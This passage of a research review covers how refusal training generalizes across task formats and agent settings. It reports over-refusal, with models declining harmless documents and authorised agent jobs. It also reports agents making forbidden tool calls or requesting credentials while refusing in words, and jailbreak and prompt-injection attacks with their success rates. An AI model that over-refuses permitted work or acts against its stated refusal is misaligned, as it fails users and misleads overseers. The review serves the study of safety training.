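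Mixed training used data from all five tasks, so its gains are not evidence of how a model handles unseen formats. They do suggest that a fixed number of training refusals works better spread over many tasks than concentrated on one.

### Safer scores from blanket refusal

Llama 1 had the lowest process rate on tasks absent from the training data. After training on 2,000 summarising refusals, it processed 22.0% of harmful documents in the other four tasks. Llama 2's lowest rate was 38.0%.

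Llama 1 had also stopped processing many harmless documents. When the researchers asked it to summarise 100 harmless news articles, it processed only 28% of them after single-task training and 9% after mixed training with 2,000 refusals. It processed more of the harmless texts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset that had also supplied some of the harmful documents, with 62% after single-task training and 54% after mixed training. For Llama 2, all four figures were between 93% and 98%. So Llama 1 had largely learned to refuse pasted documents, while Llama 2 had learned, imperfectly, to tell harmful documents from harmless ones.

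The choice of harmless data probably contributed. Alpaca consists mostly of short general instructions, so nearly every long document in the training data came with a refusal. A model can fit such data by learning to refuse long pasted texts. *Refuse without Refusal* found a comparable shortcut in chat, where training on stock refusals made models react to alarming words.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) tested a different choice of harmless examples, built from phrases in the harmful training data that come to trigger refusals. Training on 248 of these examples gave a better balance between safety and over-refusal than training on about 22,000 from Alpaca, which consistently led to strong over-refusal. For document tasks, the equivalent would be harmless documents similar to the harmful ones in length and subject, with the same instructions. But Llama 2 stayed useful with the Alpaca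 data, so the choice of harmless examples can't fully explain what went wrong with Llama 1.

### Larger and more varied collections

No published study appears to have repeated this test on a model from 2025 or 2026 by training it to refuse harmful requests in some task formats and then measuring its refusals in a format left out of training. The closest evidence comes from collections of adversarial prompts, which disguise harmful requests. This evidence is indirect because the prompts vary a request's framing and style much more than its task.

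*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, one of the largest safety datasets, with 262,000 prompts and responses. It has four parts: direct harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble direct harmful ones, and harmless requests written in the style of the disguised ones. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples with all refusals removed and up to 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak. They then left out parts of WildJailbreak to see what each contributed. The first three columns of results give attack success rates, and the last gives over-refusal.

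| Safety data | Direct requests | Disguised requests | Jailbreak prompts from another source | Harmless requests in disguised style, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Direct only, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised only, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful only, direct and disguised | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
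| All four parts | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

Transfer was uneven here too, and stronger from the more varied data to the simpler requests than the other way round. Training on disguised requests lowered the attack success rate for direct ones by 38.3 points, while training on direct requests lowered the rate for disguised ones by only 13.5 points.

The column for prompts from another source best shows how the model handles new material. Adding harmless examples to the harmful ones lowered the attack success rate there from 36.7% to 14.0%, even though none of the added examples was a refusal. A model that sees only harmful requests in an odd style can learn to refuse the style. When harmless requests come in the same style, the model has to respond to what the user is asking for, which probably generalizes better to new prompts. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because the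 two runs also differed in the amount of data.

The amount of safety data also mattered. As few as 2,000 WildJailbreak examples made a clear difference, but the model needed up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general ones, before it handled more than 95% of harmful and harmless test requests well. A later experiment suggests that longer training can undo part of the gain. *Command-V* (2025) used 10,000 WildJailbreak prompts to train a small add-on for Llama 3.2 3B. Attack success on WildJailbreak's own test prompts fell from 31.3% to as low as 5.65% partway through training, but was back up to 12.2% by the end.

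More recent evidence suggests that models may need less variety in their training data. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) adjusts selected attention heads, the components with which a model relates words to one another. After training on plain harmful requests alone, models rejected 96.44% of attacks on average, compared with 96.58% after training on three kinds of attack. Over-refusal was also about the same, at 10.32% and 10.08%. This is hard to reconcile with the weak transfer from direct requests in *WildTeaming at Scale*, but the starting models may explain the difference. The WildJailbreak experiment started with a model that had no refusals, while a method that only rescales existing components may work by making existing refusals easier to trigger. If so, a well-trained current model might need fewer examples per format than the Llama experiments imply. This is still a guess, because *AttentionSwitch*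 varied the type of attack but did not test other tasks such as translation, summarising and code.

### Refusals in code

Code models can write malicious programs on request and leave security flaws in legitimate ones. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) built a set of about 93,000 direct safety prompts for Python, of which 69,000 are meant to elicit insecure code and 24,000 ask for help with malicious activity. They added 27,000 disguised versions and 6,500 multi-turn conversations.

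When the researchers rewarded a model only for avoiding security flaws, it learned that it could do this by replying without code. They then gave the full reward only to replies with secure code, and 0.8 of it to refusals. Liu and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning on written answers is costly and works poorly in unfamiliar situations, and they trained their model to reason about safety rules instead.

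A rival team, Zeng, Dabas and colleagues (2025), relied much more on the data alone in *Data is All You Need (Almost)*. They started with an 8-billion-parameter code model that had no safety training. In each round they trained it, collected its failures, corrected them and added the corrected examples to the data. The final dataset held 16,695 refusals of malicious requests, 45,239 examples of secure code and 55,374 examples of ordinary work.

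| Model | Malicious requests, single turn: code written | Malicious requests, several turns: code written | Harmless requests after a suspicious conversation: score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.0% | 91.5% | 98.3% |
| After the first round | 6.7% | 45.7% | 71.1% |
| After the second round | 2.2% | 62.7% | 59.3% |
| Final system | 1.4% | 34.0% | 96.6% |

Two rounds of training almost eliminated failures on single requests but left the model weak in longer conversations. The model also became much worse at answering a harmless request that followed a suspicious conversation. The final round added multi-turn attacks to the data, and both problems shrank.

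Zeng and colleagues cannot credit all of that improvement to the data, because the final system also divides the work between two models. One decides whether to refuse, and the other writes the code if the first does not refuse. Their scoring was also crude, since it counted any reply containing a block of Python as a failure, whatever the program did. When a language model judged the same multi-turn conversations, failures fell slightly between the first and second rounds, from 39.0% to 35.6%, so the apparent rise to 62.7% may come partly from the scoring rule.

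Both projects improved how code models handle code requests, but neither tested whether the refusals extended to tasks outside programming. Tasks in which a model acts through tools need their own training data.

Harmful compliance seems to transfer between task formats easily, while refusal does not. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on 300 harmful instructions from general subjects with compliant answers. Its attack success rates on three malicious-coding tests then ranged from 91.6% to 98.5%, higher than after training on 300 harmful code examples. A customer's later fine-tuning may therefore undo refusals learned from a large safety dataset, even when the customer's data have nothing to do with code.

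Tian and colleagues reduced the damage by adding two terms to every training step. One keeps the model's choice of first word close to the original model's, and the other trains it on complete refusals to eight trusted prompts. The defence lowered attack success by 72 points on average. It preserves a model's existing refusals, so it complements wider safety data but cannot replace it.

### Retraining after a new failure

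Users will find forms of request that even broad safety data don't cover. A developer can then collect examples of the new form and retrain the model. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) did this for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered some harmful requests when users put them in the past tense. The training data contained past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, 394 in total, each paired with a refusal, and the test used 50 other requests. When refusals made up 2% of the training mix, attack success over 20 attempts per request was 24%, and the model refused 6% of borderline but acceptable requests. With a larger share of refusals, the model refused more of these acceptable requests.

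A known gap is fairly easy to close with refusals in the right form, as in Li and colleagues' experiment with rewritten text, and the main concern is then speed.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tried to block each type of attack after seeing just one successful example. They used a language model to write up to 1,000 variants of that example with other harmful aims, then trained on the variants together with ordinary user requests. In the most effective version, this training updated an input classifier, a separate model that checks each request before it reaches the main model.

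The researchers tested six types of attack on three models, all from 2024 or earlier. On average, retraining the classifier lowered attack success by 99.6% for new attacks of the same types and by 93.6% for altered versions that the classifier had not seen. Most of the benefit came from the generated variants. Retraining on repeated copies of the one observed example instead left an average attack success rate of 12%, compared with about 1.3% with 1,000 variants per type. Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly.

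One of the six types comes close to testing an unseen format. The training examples placed a harmful request inside a table or a program for the model to complete, and the altered versions used a paragraph instead. The main figures combine this type with five others that have little to do with the task, so they don't show how well the classifier handled the new format.

Rapid retraining also requires the developer to notice failures, and Peng and colleagues assume that harmful responses can be recognised after the model has sent them. They consider the approach better suited to cases where each failure does limited damage. If a single response could cause serious harm, retraining afterwards is too late to prevent it.

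## Adding tool-use and agent tasks to the safety data

An agent can do harm through its tool calls, regardless of what it writes to the user. Safety data built from questions, documents and code contain few examples of this, so several groups have added agent tasks, pairing harmful tasks with refusals and harmless ones with completed work. Models trained this way refuse harmful tool-use tasks far more often, even when the tools were not in the training data. It is much less clear whether they would also refuse in an interface missing from the data, such as a desktop controlled by mouse and keyboard.

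### Refusing in chat, complying in the browser

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) introduced BrowserART, a test set of 100 harmful tasks for a browser agent, each paired with an equivalent chat request. In 47 tasks, the agent has to produce harmful text and send or post it. The other 53 need a series of actions, such as repeatedly trying to log in to someone else's account. Most tasks ran on imitation websites. A task counts as a success for the attacker if the model attempts it.

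GPT-4o attempted 12% of the harmful requests in chat and 74% as a browser agent. The agent based on GPT-4 Turbo attempted 67%, while those based on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted only 11% and 10%. These models are all from 2024, so the rates are out of date, but two control experiments are still informative. In one, the researchers put about 25,000 tokens of an unrelated web page in front of each chat request, and only Gemini 1.5 became less safe. In the other, they gave the models the browser tasks with dummy tools for actions such as sending email, and the models were about as safe as in chat.

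So neither a long input nor the presence of tools explained the drop on its own. A working browser agent has both, along with the contents of the current page and a record of its earlier actions. Kumar and colleagues suspect that refusal training mostly covers short inputs and includes few browser tasks, which is the mismatched-generalization explanation again. They did not test this by training a model on browser refusals.

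Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, compared the text responses and tool calls of six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models worked with mock tools in six regulated fields, such as finance and pharmaceuticals, and users tried to get them to retrieve restricted data. Some system prompts were neutral, some stressed safety and others encouraged tool use. A program checked every tool call against fixed rules.

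Under the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 ended 266 runs with a refusal, but in 211 of them (79.3%) it had also made a forbidden tool call. This rate was 7.2% for Claude and between 34.3% and 53.2% for the other four models. The safety prompt lowered the rates to between 1.0% and 31.3%, but 219 such cases remained across the six models.

These numbers are harder to interpret because Cartagena and Teixeira looked for a refusal in the final message, which comes after the tool calls. A model may have fetched the data and then declined to pass it on. That is a different failure from refusing a task and then carrying it out, though the access was still forbidden and, on a real system, would already have happened.

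The models are also hard to compare. With the neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the others. But Claude used no tools at all in 74% of its runs, and in runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude mostly avoids tools and is no better than the other models at choosing between them. However, a model that refuses a bad request immediately makes no tool calls, so excluding runs without tool calls excludes its best refusals.

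### Why a refusal in words may not stop an action

An agent runs in a loop. The model writes some text, and the surrounding program executes any tool call in it, adds the result to the model's input and prompts the model for the next step. If the model apologises without calling a tool, nothing is executed at that step, but the program may prompt it again. If the model writes an apology and a tool call in the same message, the program can execute the call anyway. In some of the BrowserART logs, agents apologised several times and then began the task.

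This makes each refusal less secure than it would be in chat. Suppose a model declines with probability 0.9 at every step, independently of the others. The probability that it declines ten times in a row is

$$0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$$

In practice, an agent's steps are not independent, since a model that has refused once will probably refuse again. But an agent that gets repeated chances to comply still needs to refuse more reliably than a chatbot does, unless the program running it ends the task at the first refusal.

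Training may also teach a model to apologise and then carry out the harmful request anyway, if the grader rewards apologetic text. Kumar and colleagues suggest that something like this happened. Cartagena and Teixeira propose that models choose words and tool calls through partly separate internal processes, and that safety training has mainly affected the process that chooses words. Their most striking evidence comes from GPT-5.2, which sometimes masked personal data in its text while sending the same data in full through a tool. They present this explanation as a hypothesis, because observing a model's behaviour can't show which internal processes produced it.

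One Claude run points to another cause. In its reasoning, the model identified an attempt to manipulate it and decided not to go along, but it then requested four sets of production credentials on the grounds that the access controls would stop anything improper. It judged the request correctly but wrongly left the access controls to block it. Safety data for agents therefore have to show what the model should do, as well as what it should say.

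### AgentAlign: harmful and harmless tasks from the same plans

Writing such data by hand is expensive, and language models asked to invent agent tasks often leave out information that the agent needs. *AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a six-step procedure that starts from general plans of action and turns them into specific requests.

1. **List the actions.** The researchers defined 42 general abilities, such as searching the web or managing files, and 64 narrow types of harm.
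2. **Build behaviour chains.** A chain is a sequence of one to five of these abilities that somebody could use to do harm. The researchers wrote a few, had a language model propose more and removed the implausible ones by hand, which left 240.
3. **Simulate the tools.** Each ability got several imitation tools, so web search could mean any of three search engines. A chain with $N$ steps and $M$ tools per step has $M^N$ versions. With three steps and three tools for each, that makes 27.
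4. **Write the requests.** A language model wrote harmful requests for these versions, then harmless requests from the same chains. It also wrote borderline requests that involve sensitive actions for a legitimate purpose, such as security testing.
5. **Check them.** One automatic check removed "harmful" requests with an innocent reading and "harmless" ones with a dangerous reading. In another, a model that almost never refused tried to carry out the requests, which exposed any with missing details.
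6. **Add the responses.** For harmless requests, Mistral Large completed the job with the simulated tools, and the record of its steps became the training example. For harmful ones, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a refusal. The researchers discarded wrong refusals and wrong compliance.

Using the same tool chains for harmful and harmless requests is the most useful part of the design, because it discourages the model from refusing certain combinations of tools whatever their purpose. The harmless requests in a disguised style in WildJailbreak similarly discourage refusals based on style alone. The final dataset has 18,749 examples, including 4,010 ordinary tool-use examples from two public collections. Three annotators checked a sample of 100 generated requests, and a majority accepted 93% of them.

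Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three small models and tested them on AgentHarm, a benchmark with 176 harmful tool-use tasks and a harmless counterpart for each. AgentHarm scores agents mostly on whether they made particular tool calls with the right details. The task score in the table is the average share of each harmless task that the model completed.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused, before | After | Harmless tasks refused, before | After | Harmless task score, before | After |
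|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.0% | 79.5% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 69.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.6% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 5.7% | 53.4% | 64.2% |
| Functionary Small v3.2 | 52.8% | 88.6% | 0.6% | 12.5% | 45.9% | 53.5% |

Refusals increased greatly, and two of the models also became better at harmless tasks, presumably because the data include many worked examples of tool use. The downside is clearest for Functionary, which went from refusing almost no harmless tasks to refusing one in eight. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 86.4% of the harmful tasks and 15.9% of the harmless ones.

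The trained models often made progress on the harmful tasks they failed to refuse. Ministral's average score on the harmful tasks it accepted fell from 67.4% before training to 50.8% after. Training reduced how often Ministral accepted harmful tasks much more than it reduced this score.

A system prompt telling Ministral to refuse harmful tasks had little effect by itself, raising the model's refusal rate from 0.0% to 0.6%. After AgentAlign training, the same prompt raised the rate from 79.5% to 88.6%, but refusals of harmless tasks rose to 18.2%. Qwen with both the training and the prompt refused 97.2% of harmful tasks and 29.0% of harmless ones.

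Tests that removed part of the training data support mixing harmful and harmless examples. Without the harmless examples, Qwen's score on harmless tasks fell from 64.2% to about 35%, and it refused more of them. When the harmful examples were removed instead, it lost most of its safety gain, so practice with tools doesn't by itself teach a model when to decline.

### How far AgentHarm differs from the training data

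AgentHarm has its own hand-written tasks, tools and categories of harm, so a model that refuses these tasks has done more than memorise the training requests. But AgentHarm and the training data both give the model a written instruction and a list of tools to call. The result therefore shows transfer to new requests and tools within a format the models had already seen.

The tasks also share a less obvious feature. Zhang and colleagues define the decision as a function $F$ that takes an instruction $x$ and a set of tools $T$:

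$$F(x,T)\in\{\text{execute},\text{refuse}\}$$

The function doesn't account for what the agent learns during the task. In the training data, harmful instructions lead directly to a refusal, and AgentHarm's instructions are also openly malicious from the start. But an agent may discover a problem only partway through a task, when a file turns out to belong to someone else or a web page asks for a password. Zhang and colleagues tested only on AgentHarm, so their results don't show whether the trained models would stop at that point.

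### Rewarding the whole trajectory

A trajectory is the complete record of a task: the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the results and its final response. Reinforcement learning can score the whole record, so training can discourage a bad action partway through the task. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives each trajectory four scores.

- **Tool-use safety** covers which tools the agent chose and in what order.
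- **Argument safety** covers the details it passed to them, such as a recipient or a file name.
- **Response safety** covers what it told the user.
- **Helpfulness** covers whether it accomplished a legitimate goal.

For every training task, GPT-5.1 wrote a list of yes-or-no criteria under the relevant headings. One criterion might be that the agent must call a particular tool. Ordinary program code checks all of them except whether the model refused, which a judge model decides. If $c_{ij}$ is 1 when the trajectory $\tau$ meets criterion $j$ under heading $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the importance of that criterion, the score for the heading is

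$$r_i(\tau)=2\,\frac{\sum_j \alpha_{ij}c_{ij}}{\sum_j \alpha_{ij}}-1$$

This runs from −1 when the trajectory meets no criteria to 1 when it meets all of them. The overall score is a weighted average, with a weight $w_i$ for each heading:

$$R(\tau)=\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose an agent picks the right tools and writes a safe response, scoring 1 for each. It meets half of the argument criteria, weighted by importance, for a score of 0, and fails to finish the job, for a score of −1. With equal weights, the overall score is 0.25. A single pass-or-fail judgement would not show that the arguments were the unsafe part. Breaking an essential rule brings a penalty for the whole heading, and unfinished trajectories get a fixed score of −0.5. The model also loses 0.6 for leaving its final reasoning empty, because otherwise it could learn to skip the reasoning.

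During training, the model attempts each task eight times. Attempts that score above the average of the eight become more likely, and the rest less likely. The data contained 2,000 harmful tasks, 235 sensitive ones and 118 harmless ones. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. In the first four columns, lower numbers are safer. InjecAgent hides malicious instructions in tool results, and AgentSecurityBench adds them to the user's prompt. The last column shows results on a test of ordinary tool use.

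| Training | AgentHarm, harm score | Agent-SafetyBench, unsafe outcomes | InjecAgent, attack success | AgentSecurityBench, attack success | Ordinary tool use, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.1% | 5.5% | 91.3% | 83.7% |
| Supervised examples | 8.1% | 43.8% | 21.9% | 82.5% | 57.6% |
| DPO | 6.2% | 52.8% | 4.0% | 87.5% | 60.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, simple rule | 0.0% | 29.4% | 2.3% | 65.0% | 80.8% |
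| Reinforcement learning, RUBAS | 0.0% | 16.3% | 0.1% | 47.3% | 79.5% |

For harmful tasks, the simple rule rewards a refusal only if the model calls no tools. This alone brought the AgentHarm score to zero, so the finer scoring shows no added benefit on openly malicious requests. The benefit appears on Agent-SafetyBench, which covers many other kinds of failure. Supervised training helped on AgentHarm but made the model four times as vulnerable to instructions hidden in tool results, a sign that its safer behaviour did not carry over to a different kind of threat.

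However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the data changed too. The supervised examples came from Gemini 2.5 Flash and passed through a different safety filter. The results were also weaker on other models. Qwen3-14B still had a 78.0% attack success rate on AgentSecurityBench after RUBAS training, and GLM-4.7-Flash did not improve on that benchmark. With the simple rule, GLM-4.7-Flash stopped producing usable tool calls, so the finer scores at least made training more stable.

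Removing only the response score from the Qwen3-8B reward lowered average safety on the four benchmarks from 84.1% to 72.1%, and removing only the tool score lowered it to 78.4%. Removing only the argument score raised safety to 90.3% but lowered accuracy in ordinary tool use by 3.8 points. An agent that gets its tool calls wrong may look safer because it accomplishes less. Over-refusal is also a real possibility, since only 5% of the training tasks were harmless. The ordinary tool-use test would miss it, and the main results include no harmless tasks that resemble dangerous ones.

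### Whether later training removes the refusals

Developers usually keep training a model after safety training. They may train it to be a better agent, which can weaken its refusals even when all the new examples are harmless.

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained several models on harmless web or programming tasks. Llama-3.1-8B completed 23.8% of a set of harmful web tasks before this training and 61.9% after it, while its refusal rate fell from 31.8% to 7.9%. After training on programming tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 77.8% of harmful tasks, up from 50.2%, and refused 3.2%, down from 19.9%.

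Part of the rise in harmful completions comes from the models getting better at completing tasks. Llama completed only 2.4% of ordinary tasks on a separate web benchmark before training and 22.4% afterwards, so before training it had probably failed at some harmful tasks that it was willing to try. The effect is clearer in Qwen2.5-7B, whose harmful completions rose from 14.3% to 57.1% even though its refusals also rose, from 3.2% to 12.7%. The falling refusal rates of Llama and Gemini are therefore better evidence that training eroded their safety than the completion rates are.

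Llama could still refuse after training. Before training, all its refusals on the web tasks began with "I cannot", and training made it much more likely to open with a step of the task. When Hahm and colleagues forced the trained model's response to begin with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its success on ordinary tasks fell by more than half. An automatic search found better opening words, which raised refusals with little loss of ordinary performance.

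A test that checks only the reply can also miss erosion of a model's safety training. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, rewarded Qwen and Llama models for answering factual questions using a search engine. The models' refusal scores on harmful requests stayed within a point of the original models' scores. But when the researchers made the models search before any refusal, the safety of the search queries fell by up to 68.6% for Qwen and 69.6% for Llama relative to the original models. Even without this intervention, the trained Llama model issued harmful queries in 57.1% of cases when it had web access.

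This likely happened because the reward favoured queries that closely matched the question, which is useful for a factual question but unsafe for a harmful one. The researchers then added a penalty for queries that moved the model's internal representation in a direction associated with harmful searches. The penalty restored the original level of safety within 200 training steps, without using harmful requests in training or lowering accuracy.

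*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. The study used ToolEmu, a set of 144 simulated tasks in which most requests are legitimate but leave room for a careless mistake. In one task, a user asks the model to increase a patient's dose of a medicine without giving the amount. The original Qwen2.5-7B guessed a dose and entered it. After safety training, it asked the user to confirm the amount.

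Plaut trained four small models with DPO, for safety, for helpfulness, or for one and then the other. If $S$ is the safety score of a model trained only for safety, $H$ that of a model trained only for helpfulness and $SH$ that of a model trained for safety and then helpfulness, the share of the safety gain that persists is

$$\frac{SH-H}{S-H}$$

For instance, scores of 2.5, 1.0 and 2.26 would give 1.26/1.5, or 0.84. The average in the experiment was also 0.84, meaning that 84% of the safety gain remained after the helpfulness training. When the order was reversed, almost none of the helpfulness gain remained. Across all the training runs, safer models tended to be less helpful, and training for both goals at once did not avoid this trade-off.

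Plaut's results don't contradict those of Hahm and colleagues, because they measure a different kind of safety. Plaut acknowledges that weak helpfulness training could also explain the results. The helpfulness scores in the training data were almost unrelated to the safety scores, so the training may have done little to push the model away from safe behaviour.

The studies also differ in how the models learned to refuse. The refusals that eroded came from the original developers' training, which may have included few agent tasks, while Plaut taught safety in the same format as the later training. Safety training may last longer when it uses agent tasks. An experiment on computer use is consistent with this idea, but none of these studies compared the two cases directly.

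### From tool calls to screens

A computer-use agent sees screenshots and acts with a mouse and keyboard instead of a list of named tools, so a harmful task may consist of clicks that each look harmless. Kang, Yin and colleagues (*Beyond Task Completion*, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B for this setting with 2,199 trajectories of ordinary work, 460 trajectories in which the agent avoids a hazard such as a fake website and still finishes the task, and 81 refusals. The refusals covered openly harmful instructions and situations with no safe way to continue.

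The researchers measured ordinary ability on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and safety on OS-BLIND, where an instruction that looks harmless can lead to harm in its context. They trained on each data mixture for the same number of steps.

| Training data | OSWorld tasks completed | OS-BLIND harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary work and hazard avoidance | 53.2% | 13.0% |
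| Ordinary work and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary work and extra refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

Adding the 81 refusals to the other two kinds of data raised the rate of avoided harm from 13.0% to 66.3%. The refusals probably taught the model that stopping is an acceptable way to end a computer task, since so few examples could hardly have taught it what harm is. Adding more refusals did not make the model any safer and lowered its performance on ordinary tasks, much as in some of the document experiments.

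OS-BLIND counts any run without the harmful outcome as safe, so an agent that fails out of confusion scores as well as one that recognises the danger. The steady OSWorld results make it unlikely that the model had just become incompetent, but they don't rule out needless refusals on harmless tasks that look suspicious.

Further reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks raised the OSWorld score to 54.2% and lowered the rate of avoided harm only slightly, from 66.3% to 64.3%. As in Plaut's experiment, the model kept most of the safety behavior it had learned as an agent.

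These studies still trained and tested models in the same format. None of them taught a model to refuse harmful tool calls and then tested it on tasks done through a screen, or the reverse. BrowserART gives indirect evidence that refusals may not carry over between interfaces, since models that refused its tasks when given dummy tools often attempted them in a working browser. That result comes from older models whose safety data is unknown, but it gives developers a reason to test each interface separately. Researchers have also tried circuit breakers, which act on a model's internal representations, and monitors that check tool calls before they run.

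### Malicious requests and over-refusal in 2026 models

Some developers test for malicious use of agents before releasing a model and describe the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's cards cover coding agents, computer use and automated influence campaigns. Its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model refuses malicious cyber requests in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refuses acceptable requests more often. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5, from the same month, scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests.

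A model's safety in chat and its safety as an agent don't always change together. In September 2026, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a commentary on the model's system card, judged that its safety as an agent was holding steady. Results can also depend on the product the model runs in. Claude Opus 4.5 refused all 150 requests in a test of malicious coding but did worse in Claude Code, according to *Anthropic’s new model is its latest frontier in the AI agent battle* (2025), a news article. None of these results shows which kind of training caused the differences.

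Over-refusal now seems to be at least as large a problem as unsafe behaviour for the strongest agents. In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) wrote versions of the same agent job that vary in whether it looks risky and whether the agent has permission to do it. A language model simulated the tools, and automatic judges examined every action and its effects. GPT-5.5 behaved safely on 99.5% of the unauthorised jobs that looked routine but completed only 28.7% of the authorised jobs that looked risky. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 99.9% and 40.4% on the same measures. Kimi K3 came closest to doing both well, with 99.5% and 58.7%.

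Most of the standard Qwen3.8-27B's failures on the authorised jobs came from caution rather than difficulty. It completed 37.1% of them, while a version with its restrictions removed completed 90.2%. Removing the restrictions also reduced the share of unauthorised jobs on which the model was safe from 97.4% to 66.4%. The software around the model made a smaller difference. GPT-5.5 completed 28.1% of the authorised jobs in Codex, a coding agent, and 36.6% in OpenClaw, which pushes the model to keep using tools until the job is done. Its safety was almost the same in both.

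In many of these jobs, the agent can find out what it is allowed to do only by starting work and reading the files or permissions it finds. Refusals that depend on the opening instruction, like those in AgentAlign, can't teach an agent to judge whether to continue after it has started. The training data would also need tasks in which the agent starts, finds evidence of whether it has permission, and then either continues or stops.

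## Training models to reason about a safety policy before answering

A model that learns from examples of refusals has to infer what the harmful requests have in common, and it can learn something too narrow, such as an alarming word or a long pasted document. Another remedy is to teach the model the rules themselves and train it to apply them in writing before it answers, a step researchers call safety reasoning. A rule against helping people evade the police concerns what the user would get from the response, so in principle it covers requests for a translation or a program as well as chat questions.

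### Deliberative alignment step by step

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced the best-known method, which the company used for o1 and its other o-series models. These are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. OpenAI attributes many earlier safety failures to the fact that ordinary models had to respond at once, however difficult the request, and had to work out the safety rules from labelled examples. Some earlier methods started from written rules, but developers used those rules only to label the training data and never showed them to the model.

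Deliberative alignment has six steps.

1. **Train for helpfulness.** The developers train a reasoning model to be useful, without any safety data.
2. **Show it the policy.** They collect prompts labelled by type of risk and put the policy text for that type in the system prompt. With the policy in view, the model writes reasoning that refers to it, followed by an answer.
3. **Filter the results.** A judge model that can also see the policy scores each example, and the developers discard the poor ones.
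4. **Remove the policy.** They delete the policy text, which leaves the user's request, the reasoning and the answer.
5. **Fine-tune on the examples.** The reasoning cites rules that no longer appear in the prompt, so the model can reproduce it only by learning those rules.
6. **Apply reinforcement learning.** The model writes its own reasoning and answers to further prompts. The judge scores them against the policy, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

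Let $s$ be the policy, $x$ the user's request, $c$ the reasoning and $y$ the answer. The developers generate $c$ and $y$ from $s$ and $x$ together, then train the model to produce them from $x$ alone. The fine-tuning step therefore maximises the average of

$$\log p(c,y|x)=\log p(c|x)+\log p(y|x,c)$$

The first term grows as the model gets better at recalling the relevant rules from the request, and the second as it gets better at giving an answer that follows from its reasoning. Plain refusal training has only $\log p(y|x)$. In an unfamiliar format, safety reasoning can therefore fail either because the request doesn't lead the model to recall the right rule or because the model reasons well but still gives a harmful answer.

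According to the full paper's introduction, which the Chinese commentary *LLMs之o3* reproduces, fine-tuning gives the model a strong initial tendency to reason about safety, and reinforcement learning then refines that reasoning.

No human writes any of the training answers, which OpenAI presents as an advantage because it makes the method easier to scale. But Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *On Deliberative Alignment* that a model judging its own outputs during training can entrench and enlarge any mistake in the initial setup. Task formats are an obvious source of such mistakes. If the policy doesn't cover harmful text that a user pastes in for translation, or the judge model misapplies the rule, the trained model will probably learn the same error.

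### Recovering a request from its wrapper

OpenAI's published example is a request written in a simple letter-substitution code. The user asks how a pornography site can take payments that the police can't trace, and tells the model to answer in plain text without printing the decoded message.

In its reasoning, o1 decodes the request into ordinary English and writes that running the site might be legal but that the user wants to avoid law enforcement. It then checks the policy on helping with wrongdoing, concludes that following the added instruction would mean giving forbidden advice, and refuses in one sentence.

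Reasoning about a safety policy before answering addresses both of the usual explanations for weak refusals. The model can decode the request into plain English, which helps with mismatched generalization. Li and colleagues got a similar effect by making a model write out the transformed request before answering. The model can also compare the instruction with the policy before it starts its answer, which helps with competing objectives.

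Decoding matters less in other task formats. A document pasted in for translation is already readable, so whether the model refuses depends on what the policy says about translating it. In a programming or tool-use task, the model may have to infer the purpose from many small steps, which is harder than decoding text.

The example also shows only one success. OpenAI says the method generalizes strongly to unfamiliar safety scenarios, but its announcement includes no figures for this, and OpenAI does not say there whether the training prompts included encoded requests. A convincing test would leave encoded and non-English requests out of the safety training, then measure the model's responses to them.

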